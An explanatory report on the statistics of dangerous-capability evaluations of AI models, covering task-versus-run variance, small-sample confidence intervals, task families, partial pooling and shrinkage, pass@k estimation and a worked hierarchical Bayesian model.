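# Estimating dangerous AI capabilities from few tasks with hierarchical models

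## What a few dozen tasks can and cannot show

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do things that could help cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or guiding a novice through making a pathogen. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gave deception, cyber offence and weapons design as examples of skills that developers could train into a model unintentionally. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) recommended that developers check for such skills during training and immediately after. Usually, an evaluator gives the model a set of problems, counts how many it solves, and compares the result with a threshold above which the developer has promised stronger safeguards.

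Evaluations of dangerous capabilities often use only a few dozen problems, so their results are uncertain. Hierarchical statistical models, which estimate many related quantities together, can reduce this uncertainty through partial pooling, in which each estimate draws partly on results from other problems, subject areas or AI models. How much this helps depends on how informative a few dozen problems are on their own.

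The problems are few because good ones are expensive to make. A realistic hacking problem needs a working network with a real flaw, a skilled person to confirm that the flaw can be found, and a sealed environment in which an AI model can work for hours without affecting anything outside. Other specialised tests are also expensive. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, cite a set of 510 annotated legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million, and a mathematics benchmark for which more than 60 mathematicians produced about 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

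The threshold is usually first stated in words. One developer, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), sets its "High" level for biological and similar weapons at "meaningful uplift" to a person with some scientific education who wants to make a known weapon. An evaluator has to turn such wording into a number before comparing it with a count of solved problems. If the number were 40%, for example, the safeguards would be required for an AI model that would solve at least 40% of problems of this kind.

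A task is one problem, and a run is one attempt at it. A task family is a group of similar tasks, such as four variants of the same web-server flaw. The success rate of a task is the probability that the AI model solves it in a single run. It can lie between 0 and 1 because AI models generate their output partly at random. The success rate of a set of tasks is the average of these probabilities. Statisticians often work with the logit of a success rate p, which is the logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1−p)). A rate of 50% has logit 0, 10% has logit −2.2, and 1% has logit −4.6. The logit can take any value, so a statistical model can add and subtract effects on this scale without predicting a rate below 0% or above 100%.

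### Two success rates

Suppose an AI model tries 20 hacking tasks once each and solves 6. (The numbers in all the worked examples here are invented.) An evaluator who reports a success rate of "about 30%" could mean two things.

The first is the average success rate on these 20 tasks, as it would be measured if the AI model ran each of them thousands of times. The second is the average success rate across all the hacking tasks the evaluator might just as well have written. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) defines this second average precisely by treating the tasks as random draws from an unseen, infinite population. Safety decisions nearly always need the second average, because the concern is whether the AI model can break into servers beyond the 20 in the test.

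Treating the tasks as a random draw is an idealisation, though, because evaluators write them by hand and are limited to tasks they can think of and grade. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that real attacks do not come from a standardised test set, so a 60% score supports a prediction about further questions from the same set but a much weaker one about real-world performance. The statistics below account for chance variation in which tasks are drawn, but they do not correct for a badly chosen population of tasks.

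### Why more runs cannot replace more tasks

Let T be the number of tasks and R the number of runs at each. Two sources of chance affect the average score. Tasks differ in difficulty, so a different 20 would have given a different score; call the variance of the success rates across the population the between-task variance, B. And the same task can go well or badly on different runs; call the average variance of a single run around its task's own success rate the within-task variance, W. If the tasks are independent draws, and so are the runs within each task, the variance of the mean score as an estimate of the population rate is

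B/T + W/(T × R).

The number of runs, R, appears only in the second term, so increasing it shrinks that term toward zero but leaves B/T unchanged. If an evaluator cares only about these particular tasks, B drops out and the variance is W/(T × R).

For outcomes that are either solved or unsolved, B and W add up to p(1−p), where p is the population rate. With p = 0.3, the total is 0.21. Suppose B = 0.15 and W = 0.06. The standard error, the square root of the variance, is then as follows, in percentage points.

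| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error, population rate | Standard error, these tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 10.2 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 5 | 9.0 | 2.4 |
| 20 | unlimited | 8.7 | 0 |
| 40 | 1 | 7.2 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 1 | 4.6 | 2.4 |

The table shows that 40 tasks with one run each give a more precise estimate for the task population than 20 tasks with any number of runs. A common mistake is to run 20 tasks five times each and treat the results as 100 independent outcomes. This gives a standard error of 4.6 points, about half the correct figure for the population and nearly double the correct one for the fixed set.

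Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 AI models five times on each of 99 programming problems. Treating all runs as independent made intervals about half as wide as they should be for new problems and about twice as wide as they should be for the fixed set. Unlimited reruns would have narrowed the interval for the population rate by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. The gain is small because the models got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems, which left little run-to-run noise to average away. The problems were short and the randomness setting was fairly low, and reruns would help more with noisier output or more tasks of medium difficulty. In a theoretical case from Miller, where the chance of passing is spread evenly across tasks from 0 to 100%, reruns can remove up to two-thirds of the variance.

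Longer agent tasks may be just as polarised. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a small coding agent that failed 83 of 128 tasks on all eight of its runs. The agent might still be able to solve some of those 83, because an agent with a 10% chance of success on a task would fail all eight runs 43% of the time.

Reruns can still turn up a rare success, and two or three per task are enough to estimate B and W separately, which is impossible with one run per task. They also cost much less than new tasks. Zhou and colleagues give the most efficient number of runs per task as √[(W/B) × (cost of a new task / cost of a run)]. If writing a task costs 100 times as much as running it, the invented figures above give about six runs.

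Some designs can estimate performance on a fixed set of tasks more precisely than uniform sampling. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) run every task once and a random subset twice, and use the disagreements between paired runs to bound the error. On one coding benchmark, their intervals were narrower than those from uniform sampling in 15 of 16 cases, by a median of about 31%. This method does not reduce uncertainty about tasks outside the set.

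### Intervals from twenty tasks

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would contain the true value in 95% of repetitions. For a count of solved tasks, a good choice is the Wilson interval. It contains every rate p for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error computed at p itself. Write q for the observed rate and z for 1.96. The centre of the interval is

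(q + z²/2T) / (1 + z²/T)

and the distance from the centre to each end is

(z/2T) × √(4Tq(1−q) + z²) / (1 + z²/T).

With q = 0.3 and T = 20, the centre is 0.332 and the distance is 0.187, so the interval runs from about 15% to 52%. The 40% threshold is well inside that interval, so we can't tell from these twenty tasks whether the AI model is above or below it.

A Bayesian analysis gives nearly the same result. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution describing the analyst's beliefs about the success rate before seeing the results. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data to give the posterior, the updated distribution. A 95% credible interval is a range that contains 95% of the posterior probability. With a flat prior, under which every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, 6 successes and 14 failures give a Beta(7, 15) posterior. Its mean is 32%, and its central 95% credible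 interval runs from 15% to 52%.

Bowyer and colleagues chose the flat prior because it adds almost nothing to the data. A more informative prior would give a narrower interval, but they warn that the information needed to set one correctly is usually unavailable or unreliable. Partial pooling is meant to supply that information from measured results.

If the AI model solves 0 of 20 tasks, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its true success rate is about 14%. This is the rate p at which the chance of twenty straight failures, (1−p)^20, equals 0.05. A model that succeeds on one task in eight would still fail all 20 about 7% of the time. Lowering the bound to 5% would take 59 tasks without a success, and lowering it to 1% would take 299.

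Even the 14% bound applies only to the AI model as the evaluator ran it, with those tools and instructions. Barnett and Thiergart cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a class of software flaws, but 71% with better supporting software. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports that errors in using tools account for half or more of the failures in many agent evaluations, and that the UK's AI Security Institute had underestimated hacking ability because AI models sometimes refused the task. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations give lower bounds on capability but cannot give upper bounds. That seems right for capability in the widest sense, whereas the 14% is an upper bound on the success rate under one set-up.

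Many evaluators use a simpler interval called the normal approximation, which is q ± 1.96√(q(1−q)/T), where q is the observed success rate and T is the number of tasks. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent outcomes follow a bell curve. For 6 successes in 20 tasks, it gives a tolerable interval of 10% to 50%. For 0 in 20, it gives an interval of zero width at 0%, even though twenty failures don't prove that success is impossible.

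Bowyer and colleagues used simulations to measure how often each kind of interval contains the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates uniformly from 0 to 1 and generated 200 artificial evaluations for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval from the normal approximation contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Coverage was worse at smaller sizes, partly because the interval has zero width, and so misses the true rate, whenever an AI model solves none or all of the questions. When true rates are spread uniformly, every count of solved questions from 0 to T is equally likely, so this happens with probability 2/(T+1), which caps coverage at 82% for 10 questions and 50% for 3.

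Low success rates make the interval even less reliable. If the true rate is 5% and there are 20 tasks, the AI model has a 36% chance of solving none of them, and the supposed 95% interval contains the true rate only about 64% of the time. In the simulations, the Wilson interval and the Bayesian interval with a flat prior performed well at both small and large sample sizes.

### Partial progress: the milestone method

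In 2024 a Google DeepMind team led by Mary Phuong tried to get more information from each task by dividing it into milestones. The evaluator starts the AI model at each milestone as though it had passed the earlier ones, estimates its chance of passing that stage, and multiplies the chances together. If an AI model passes each of two stages one time in 20, it completes the task one time in 400. A hundred full runs would probably produce no successes, while a hundred runs at each stage would produce about five per stage. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, confirmed that the method reduces variance, then tested it on ten multi-step tasks. When they counted a full run as a success only if the AI model passed every milestone in order, the estimates were good for nine of the ten. When they graded only the final answer,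 the estimates were too low, and for seven tasks the true rate fell outside the 97.5% interval, because AI models had found routes that the milestones left out. Results with no successes at any milestone also need careful interpretation. On one DeepMind task, two AI models each failed all ten runs at each of the four milestones, and the team reported an upper bound below 1 in 2,700 on the chance of completing the task in a single attempt. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculated what forty such failures imply for an agent that keeps trying. Its chance of finishing stays below 1% for at least 169 tries at individual milestones if every failure sends it back to the start, but for at least 10 if it keeps its progress.

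### Tasks that come in families

The intervals for 6 of 20 and 0 of 20 assume twenty independent draws. Evaluators more often write families of related tasks, which makes even the sample size hard to define. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, quoted in *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025), gave the example of a test with 3 topics, 150 questions and 10 samples per question.

Clustered standard errors are the usual correction. If the same 20 tasks form five families of four, and the AI model solved 4, 2, 0, 0 and 0 tasks in them, the overall rate of 30% implies 1.2 expected successes per family. The differences from that figure are 2.8, 0.8, −1.2, −1.2 and −1.2, and their squares add up to 12.8. Dividing the square root of that sum by the 20 tasks gives a clustered standard error of 17.9 percentage points, compared with 10.2 for the ordinary one. The 20 tasks therefore give about as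 much information as 6.6 independent ones. On a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. The Python library *evalci* (2026) automates the calculation.

Task families matter much more on some benchmarks than on others. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) compared two ways of choosing 100 school mathematics problems. Scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. The 2.7 is somewhat low because 100 templates use up much of the pool of 250. On a benchmark of software bugs from 12 code repositories, by contrast, differences between repositories accounted for only about 3% of the variance in outcomes.

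The correction is weakest where evaluators of dangerous capabilities need it most. With five families, the clustered standard error is calculated from only five numbers, and if the AI model solves no tasks, both it and the ordinary standard error are zero. Qiu tested a similar method that resamples whole families from the results. Its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates and 53% of the time with two repositories. It worked better to estimate ρ, the correlation between tasks in the same family, from other data, either a pilot on different questions or the published results of other AI systems. The ordinary interval is then widened by a factor of √(1 + (m−1)ρ), where m is the number of tasks in each family. For the average score on single attempts, the widened intervals contained the true score between 93% and 98% of the time.

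## How pooling narrows an estimate

A family of similar tasks adds less information to an overall score than the same number of unrelated tasks. But when an evaluator wants a separate estimate for each group of tasks, results from the other groups can make that estimate more precise. Suppose an AI model attempts 12 hacking tasks, once each, in each of five domains. It solves 2 tasks in cryptography, 4 in reverse engineering, 5 in network intrusion, 6 in privilege escalation and 10 in web attacks. The evaluator wants the model's average success rate in each domain across all the tasks someone could have written for it.

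No pooling treats each domain separately, so the estimate for web attacks is 10/12, or 83%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 55% to 95%. Complete pooling assumes that all five domains have the same success rate and estimates it from all 60 tasks. This gives 27/60, or 45%, with a standard error of only 6.4 percentage points. That precision depends on the assumption of equal rates, and the results are evidence against it, because counts this spread out would occur only about 2% of the time if the rates were equal. Partial pooling moves each domain's estimate from its own result towards the average, by an amount that the data determine.

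### The shrinkage formula

Let θ be a domain's true success rate and y its observed rate. The simplest statistical model for partial pooling, the normal-normal model, uses two bell curves. The true rates vary between domains around a mean μ with standard deviation τ (tau), the between-group spread. Each observed rate varies around its domain's true rate with variance s², the sampling variance. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of θ is proportional to the product of the two curves:

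exp(−(y−θ)²/2s²) × exp(−(θ−μ)²/2τ²).

This product is another bell curve in θ. Its precision, which is the inverse of its variance, is the sum of the two precisions, 1/s² + 1/τ². Its mean is the average of y and μ, weighted by those precisions. Rearranging gives

estimate = μ + w(y − μ), with w = τ²/(τ² + s²),

and a posterior variance of w × s². The number w is the own-data weight. If the domains barely differ, τ is near 0, so w is too, and the formula approaches complete pooling. If they differ a great deal, w is near 1 and each domain keeps almost exactly its own result. The pull towards μ is called shrinkage.

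The evaluator has to estimate μ, s² and τ from the results. The average, 45%, is the estimate of μ. With one run at each of 12 tasks, s² is about 0.45 × 0.55 / 12 = 0.0206. Estimating τ takes an extra step because observed rates vary more than true ones. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, point out that tasks with identical true success rates can show different observed rates after a limited number of runs. The same holds for domains, so the variance of the observed rates estimates τ² + s², and subtracting s² gives an estimate of τ².

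The five observed rates differ from 45% by −28, −12, −3, +5 and +38 percentage points. As fractions, the squared differences add up to 0.244. Dividing by 4, one less than the number of domains, gives 0.061. Subtracting s² leaves τ² = 0.040, so τ is about 20 percentage points, and w is 0.040/0.061, or 0.66.

| Domain | Solved | No pooling | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2 of 12 | 17% | 26% |
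| Reverse engineering | 4 of 12 | 33% | 37% |
| Network intrusion | 5 of 12 | 42% | 43% |
| Privilege escalation | 6 of 12 | 50% | 48% |
| Web attacks | 10 of 12 | 83% | 70% |

Pooling lowers the standard error for each domain from 14.4 percentage points (the square root of s²) to 11.7 (the square root of w × s²). Because μ is also estimated, from five domains, a more careful calculation adds (1−w)s²/5 to the variance, which raises the standard error to 12.3.

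Using the same s² for every domain is a simplification. Putting 83% into the formula for web attacks would give an unpooled standard error of 10.8 points. However, like the normal approximation, that formula would give zero if the AI model had solved all 12 tasks. Statistical models that work with the counts directly avoid this problem.

If μ and τ are known, pooling adds as much information to each domain as 0.45 × 0.55/τ² extra tasks would, which is about six in this example. Six extra tasks would reduce the standard error from 28.7 to 16.5 points in a domain with three tasks of its own, but only from 7.2 to 6.8 in a domain with 48. If τ were 5 points instead of 20, pooling would add as much information as 99 extra tasks.

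### Exchangeability

The formula assumes that the domains are exchangeable, meaning that the joint prior probability distribution of their true rates stays the same if the domains swap labels. Before seeing any results, an evaluator who accepts this assumption considers cryptography as likely as web attacks to be the AI model's best domain.

Exchangeability requires that the evaluator have no information beforehand about which domains will have higher true rates. The rates can still differ widely, since τ can be large, and the domains can involve different skills. The rates can also be dependent. In the normal-normal model, high rates in four domains raise the estimate of μ and so the expected rate in the fifth. *The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications* (Bernardo, 1996) describes a refinement called partial exchangeability, which leads to hierarchical models. In the hacking example,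 tasks are exchangeable within a domain and domains are exchangeable with one another, but a cryptography task is not exchangeable with a web task.

A standard teaching example is Rubin's (1981) *Estimation in Parallel Randomized Experiments*, which analysed experiments in eight schools that each tested a coaching programme for the SAT, an American university entrance exam. According to a textbook passage in R Documentation's *Rubin1981*, there was no prior reason to think that any programme was more effective than another, or that some were more alike in their effects.

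Evaluators of AI models often have information that distinguishes one domain from the others. Earlier AI models may all have been weak at reverse engineering, or a developer may have removed certain material from the training data. *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022) quotes a similar objection from the statistician Oscar Kempthorne, who asked in 1972 whether an exchangeable prior was "practically realistic". The usual response is to replace the common mean μ with a separate prediction for each domain, based on what the evaluator knows, and to assume exchangeability only for the differences from those predictions. This works only if the predictions include the relevant information.

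### How uncertain the spread is

The own-data weight w depends on τ, and five domains provide very little information about τ. Under the normal-normal model, the sum of squared deviations divided by τ² + s² follows a chi-square distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, which lies between 0.48 and 11.1 in 95% of cases. Dividing the observed sum, 0.244, by those two numbers gives a 95% range for τ² + s² of 0.022 to 0.505. With s² at 0.0206, w could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.96, and the estimate for web attacks could be anywhere from 47% to 82%. The range is rough, because its upper end implies a τ of 70 percentage points, and the standard deviation of numbers between 0 and 100% cannot exceed 50. However, capping τ at 50 points lowers the largest w only to 0.92.

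Empirical Bayes estimates τ from the data and then treats that estimate as the true value, as in the table above. Full Bayes gives τ a prior and averages over its plausible values. The variance of a domain's estimate is then the average of the variances at different values of τ plus the variance of the estimate as τ changes. Empirical Bayes leaves out the second term, so its plug-in intervals can be too narrow.

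Suppose the evaluator considers every τ from 0 to 50 points equally plausible before seeing the results. (The choice of prior matters with so few domains, and the next section covers it.) Averaging over τ and allowing for uncertainty in μ leaves the estimate for web attacks at 70%, but its standard error becomes 15.0 points, slightly more than the 14.4 points without pooling. So pooling no longer makes this estimate more precise. For privilege escalation, which is close to the average, the standard error is 12.3 points, the same as under empirical Bayes.

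The two domains differ because an error in w shifts the estimate more when the result is far from the mean. Changing w by 0.1 moves the estimate by 3.8 points for web attacks but only 0.5 for privilege escalation. This is a drawback in a safety evaluation, where the highest-scoring domain usually matters most.

Empirical Bayes can also estimate τ as exactly zero, as happens with Rubin's eight schools. Their results differ by less than expected from their standard errors alone, so subtracting the sampling variance leaves nothing. Using that zero would give every school the same estimated effect and an interval that allows for no differences between schools, even though eight noisy results can't rule such differences out. Full Bayes would still give some weight to values of τ above zero.

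Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, report an extreme case of overly narrow intervals. They fitted regressions to small samples of California housing data, using a form of empirical Bayes that estimates a separate spread for each coefficient. With 20 observations, the 90% intervals contained only 31% of the coefficients calculated from the full data. Extreme values in the data may explain some of the shortfall, but each spread was also estimated from a single coefficient, which provides even less information than the five domains do.

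### What the James–Stein theorem promises

Shrinkage can be justified without assuming that the true values follow a bell curve. Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean*, studied how to estimate several means from one observation of each, where the observations are independent and normally distributed with the same known variance. The natural method is to estimate each mean by its own observation. Stein proved that with three or more means, some other method has a lower expected total squared error whatever the true means are. No method achieves this with only one or two means.

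James and Stein's *Estimation with Quadratic Loss* (1961) gave an explicit formula for shrinking observations towards zero. In units where the sampling variance is 1, it multiplies each of the k observations by 1 − (k−2)/(sum of the squared observations). If all the true means are zero, the expected total squared error is 2, compared with k for the unshrunk observations. This expected error rises towards k as the true means move away from zero, but never reaches it.

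Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, showed that this rule arises naturally from empirical Bayes. They used a version that shrinks towards the group mean, with an own-data weight of

w = 1 − (k−3)s²/S,

where S is the sum of squared deviations from the mean. For the five hacking domains, w is 1 − 2 × 0.0206/0.244 = 0.83, which puts web attacks at 77% instead of 70%. The subtraction method used earlier amounts to the same formula with k−1 in place of k−3. The two are nearly identical for 50 groups, but quite different for five.

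James and Stein's calculation shows that, with k groups, shrinking towards the group mean reduces the expected total squared error for any constant between 0 and 2(k−3). With five groups the upper limit is 4, which is the constant in the subtraction method, so the method improves on no pooling only because it replaces negative weights with zero. If τ were 20 points in the hacking example, the method would lower the expected total squared error by about 16%, compared with 27% if τ were known exactly.

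The theorem guarantees a lower expected total error across all the groups, but not a lower error for each one. Stein noted that the overall gain must come with a larger error for some groups. Efron and Morris put the worst case for a single mean at about k/4 times its unshrunk expected squared error, which is a serious risk for an unusual group. The theorem also holds when the quantities are unrelated, so it cannot show that one domain's results are evidence about another's. An evaluator who mainly cares about web attacks therefore needs a better reason to pool, such as evidence that the domains' success rates tend to be similar.

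Efron and Morris demonstrated the method on baseball. They used the batting averages of 18 players after 45 at-bats each in the 1970 season to predict their averages for the rest of it. They chose players with equal numbers of at-bats because the formula requires equal variances, and they deliberately included an exceptional hitter, Roberto Clemente. The estimated weight on each player's own data was only 0.21, so most of the early differences between players were noise.

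On a transformed scale, shrinkage cut the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01 and brought the estimate closer to the later result for 15 of the 18 players. Clemente was one of the three exceptions. He was hitting .400 at the time, the formula predicted .290, and he hit .346 over the rest of the season.

### A test on language models

In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024), Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues tested empirical Bayes as a way to estimate language models' accuracy by topic. They used four small models and a range of question-answering benchmarks, each divided into 40 to more than 200 subgroups. They drew small samples of questions 1,000 times and compared the resulting estimates with each model's accuracy on the full data.

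Their method shrinks each result towards a regression's prediction instead of a common mean. The regression used the AI model's identity, its stated confidence in its answers, and features of the topic and the text. The spread in the shrinkage formula is then the typical distance between the true accuracies and the predictions, so the method shrinks results less when the regression predicts poorly.

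On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the method's mean squared error averaged about 30% lower than with no pooling and 20% lower than with the regression alone. Its 95% intervals were about 20% narrower than the unpooled ones, and most still had coverage of at least 90%. The method worked nearly as well when the researchers analysed each AI model separately, which matters for an evaluator with only one AI model to test.

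The researchers also ran a version with the same number of questions in every subgroup. This table shows the median error across benchmarks, relative to no pooling.

| Questions per subgroup | Regression alone | Empirical Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 1.52 | 0.86 |

An error ratio of 0.81 is about what an evaluator would get by asking 12 questions instead of 10. This helps when each task is expensive, but the gain is much smaller than in baseball. As the subgroups grew, the regression alone became less accurate than no pooling, because its bias did not shrink with more questions. Empirical Bayes mostly avoided this by giving more weight to a subgroup's own data when the subgroup was larger. But it did worse than no pooling on text-generation tasks from one benchmark with mostly large subgroups, where its mean squared error was 0.0016, compared with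 0.0010 for no pooling.

Two features of this test limit how far its results apply to dangerous capabilities. The researchers had at least 40 subgroups, so they could estimate the spread far better than an evaluator with five domains can. Their intervals also have the stated coverage only on average across subgroups, so the interval for a particular subgroup may contain the true value much less often. Fogliato and colleagues warn that someone interested in only some of the subgroups should not aim to minimise the average error. That warning applies to an evaluator checking a single domain against a threshold.

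### Pooling across tasks to estimate repeated attempts

Partial pooling can also treat individual tasks as the groups and repeated runs as the data. One use is estimating pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts solves a task. For a task with success rate p, pass@k is 1 − (1−p)^k, and a benchmark's pass@k is the average across its tasks. Pass@k is often the relevant measure for misuse, because an attacker may be able to try hundreds of times and need only one success.

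The standard direct estimate of pass@k requires at least k runs of every task. To predict pass@k for k larger than the number of runs, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, fitted a beta distribution to the success rates across tasks. This distribution lies between 0 and 1, and two numbers, α and β, determine its shape. With it as a prior, a task with c successes in n runs has an estimated success rate of (α + c)/(α + β + n). This is another shrinkage formula, which gives the task's own data a weight of n/(α + β + n).

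Suppose the fit gives α = 0.2 and β = 1.8, so the average success rate is 10%. A task that the AI model failed on all 8 runs has an own-data weight of 0.8 and an estimated success rate of 2%. The estimated chance of solving it within 100 further attempts is about 39%. Without pooling, this estimate would be zero. Treating the 2% as exact would give 87%. That is too high because most tasks with eight straight failures have success rates well below 2%, while a few have much higher ones.

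Kazdan and colleagues checked their predictions on mathematics, programming and harmful-request benchmarks, each with 100 to 200 problems and 10,000 recorded attempts per problem. They used small samples of these attempts to predict pass@k for up to 1,000 attempts. Their predictions were closer to the recorded results than those of earlier methods, one of which sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. Some of the improvement may have come from sampling more attempts on the hardest problems, but the researchers could not easily isolate this effect with these data. They also note that even unlimited sampling of a fixed benchmark would not make the predictions exactly right if the beta distribution has the wrong shape.

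The shape of that distribution matters most for success rates near zero. Under a beta distribution, every task has some chance of success, so pass@k approaches 100% as attempts accumulate. In *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors* (2026), Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues compared several empirical-Bayes priors on three programming benchmarks. In one setting, where many tasks had success rates close to zero, they found that including a separate probability of a success rate of exactly zero was particularly informative. With that addition, pass@k can level off below 100%, which allows for dangerous tasks that an AI model cannot do however many attempts it gets.

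Adding tasks is not enough to determine the shape of the distribution of success rates across tasks if the number of runs per task stays fixed. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, proved that n runs per task are enough to identify only n features of this distribution, namely the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ, where p is a task's success rate. These averages determine pass@k for k up to n, but generally not for larger k.

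In the simplest case, an AI model attempts each task once and solves 10% of them. If every task has a 10% success rate, ten attempts at each would solve 65% of them. If the model always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest, ten attempts would still solve only 10%. The data would look the same in both cases, however many tasks there were, so any single estimate between 10% and 65% depends on the assumed prior. Singh and Singh therefore recommend that evaluators separately report direct estimates, the range of values compatible with the data, and forecasts that depend on a statistical model.

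## Building the statistical model for one evaluation

Like forecasts of pass@k, pooled estimates depend on an assumed distribution of success rates. To make a pooled estimate, an evaluator has to write down a statistical model, with a formula for how the results arise and a prior for each unknown quantity. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure for doing this, with accompanying software. The paper comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems.

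In their procedure, the evaluator first chooses a likelihood, the formula for the probability of the observed results given the unknown success rates. The evaluator then chooses the levels of the hierarchy and the priors, simulates data from the priors to see if the priors make sense, fits the statistical model, and checks the fit. The evaluator repeats these steps for some rival statistical models and keeps the one that predicts best.

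### Choosing the levels

In most evaluations, runs are grouped within tasks, tasks within families, and families within domains. Milletarì and Kundu use three similar levels (samples, instances and scenarios) to separate noise between runs from real differences between tasks. Leaving out a level means assuming that its groups don't differ. AI models don't fit this nesting well, because several usually attempt the same tasks. Item response models, covered in the next section, use that overlap.

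A level with only a few members is hard to include in a hierarchical model. *WorkWorlds* (2026) tested AI agents on eight tasks in a simulated company and decided against a hierarchical model because that would have meant estimating the variance between tasks from only eight of them. It instead used a generalized estimating equation, which estimates the average difference between test conditions and allows for correlated results within a task, but doesn't need a distribution of task difficulty. It calculated intervals by resampling whole tasks 10,000 times, and warned that with eight tasks the real coverage might not be 95%. Having few tasks is therefore a problem for both methods, but the prior in a Bayesian hierarchical model at least shows the reader which assumption makes up for the missing data.

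The choice of levels also affects what the overall score means. In the first example from Luettgau and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, with success rates of about 47% and 84%. The average over all questions is 78%, mostly because there were more reasoning questions. Their hierarchical estimate is about two-thirds, midway between the two domains, because it treats each domain as one draw from a population of domains. Both numbers are valid, so an evaluator should decide which one the threshold refers to before looking at the results.

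### One statistical model, line by line

Here is the statistical model for that example, with τ as the between-domain spread. The symbol ~ means "is drawn from".

correct_j ~ Binomial(n_j, p_j)

logit(p_j) = d_j

d_j ~ Normal(m, τ)

m = μ + σ × z

μ ~ Normal(0, 1), σ ~ HalfNormal(0.5), z ~ Normal(0, 1)

τ ~ HalfNormal(0.1)

The subscript j stands for the domain, either coding or reasoning. The AI model answers correct_j of the n_j questions correctly, and its chance of success on each is p_j. The second line converts that chance to a logit, d_j. The third line pools the domains using the previous section's bell curve, now on the logit scale and with mean m.

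The remaining lines are priors. A half-normal distribution is a bell curve centred on zero with the negative half removed, which suits a standard deviation because standard deviations can't be negative. The mean m is built from three parts, but we can't estimate σ from the data because there is only one z. Together, σ and z only widen the prior on m slightly, from a standard deviation of 1 to about 1.1.

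Writing a quantity as a mean plus a spread times a standard bell-curve draw is called a non-centred parameterisation, and it makes fitting easier. When τ is near zero, all the d_j must lie very close to m, and fitting software that moves through possible values in steps can get stuck in such a narrow region. If the software instead draws standard values z_j and calculates d_j as m + τz_j, the region is no longer narrow. The example in *Statistical Models*, part of the HiBayES documentation, uses this form for the groups themselves, where it helps most in small evaluations.

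The fitted success rates were 47% for coding, with a 95% credible interval from 44% to 49%, and 84% for reasoning, with an interval from 83% to 85%. Ordinary 95% intervals would be almost the same, about 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%, because pooling added little when each domain had thousands of questions. Luettgau and colleagues say the hierarchical intervals are much wider than the ordinary standard errors, but this comparison is misleading because a 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way.

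Their rule for comparing two AI models also needs care in small evaluations. They treat the models as equivalent if one credible interval lies entirely inside the other. Suppose one model solves 3 of 10 tasks and another solves 30 of 100. With flat priors, the intervals are 11% to 61% and 22% to 40%, so the models would count as equivalent, even though the first could be 20 percentage points better or worse. Calculating the posterior distribution of the difference, and how much of it lies within a margin small enough not to matter, is safer.

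### A likelihood for tasks that always pass or always fail

The binomial likelihood above works for one attempt at each of many questions. Agent evaluations often repeat each task. The plain binomial doesn't fit those repeated runs because it gives every run in a group the same chance of success.

Suppose an AI model has an average success rate of 30% and attempts each task ten times. If its success rate were 30% on every task, it would fail all ten attempts on only 2.8% of tasks and pass all ten on practically none. Real agents often do the opposite, failing every attempt or passing every attempt on most tasks.

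The beta-binomial likelihood allows for this by giving each task its own success rate, θ, drawn from a beta distribution:

successes ~ Binomial(n, θ), with θ ~ Beta(pφ, (1−p)φ).

Here n is the number of runs, p is the average success rate, and φ controls how much the tasks differ. The tasks' success rates are all close to p when φ is large and move towards 0 and 1 as φ shrinks. The correlation between two runs of the same task is 1/(1+φ), which is also the fraction of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks. In the first section's example, these differences accounted for 0.15 of the total variance of 0.21, so the correlation is 0.71 and φ is 0.4. With that φ and p at 30%, about 52% of tasks would fail all ten runs and 15% would pass all ten.

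The plain binomial model treats repeated runs of the same task as independent outcomes, which is the mistake described in the first section, so its standard errors for the task population are far too small.

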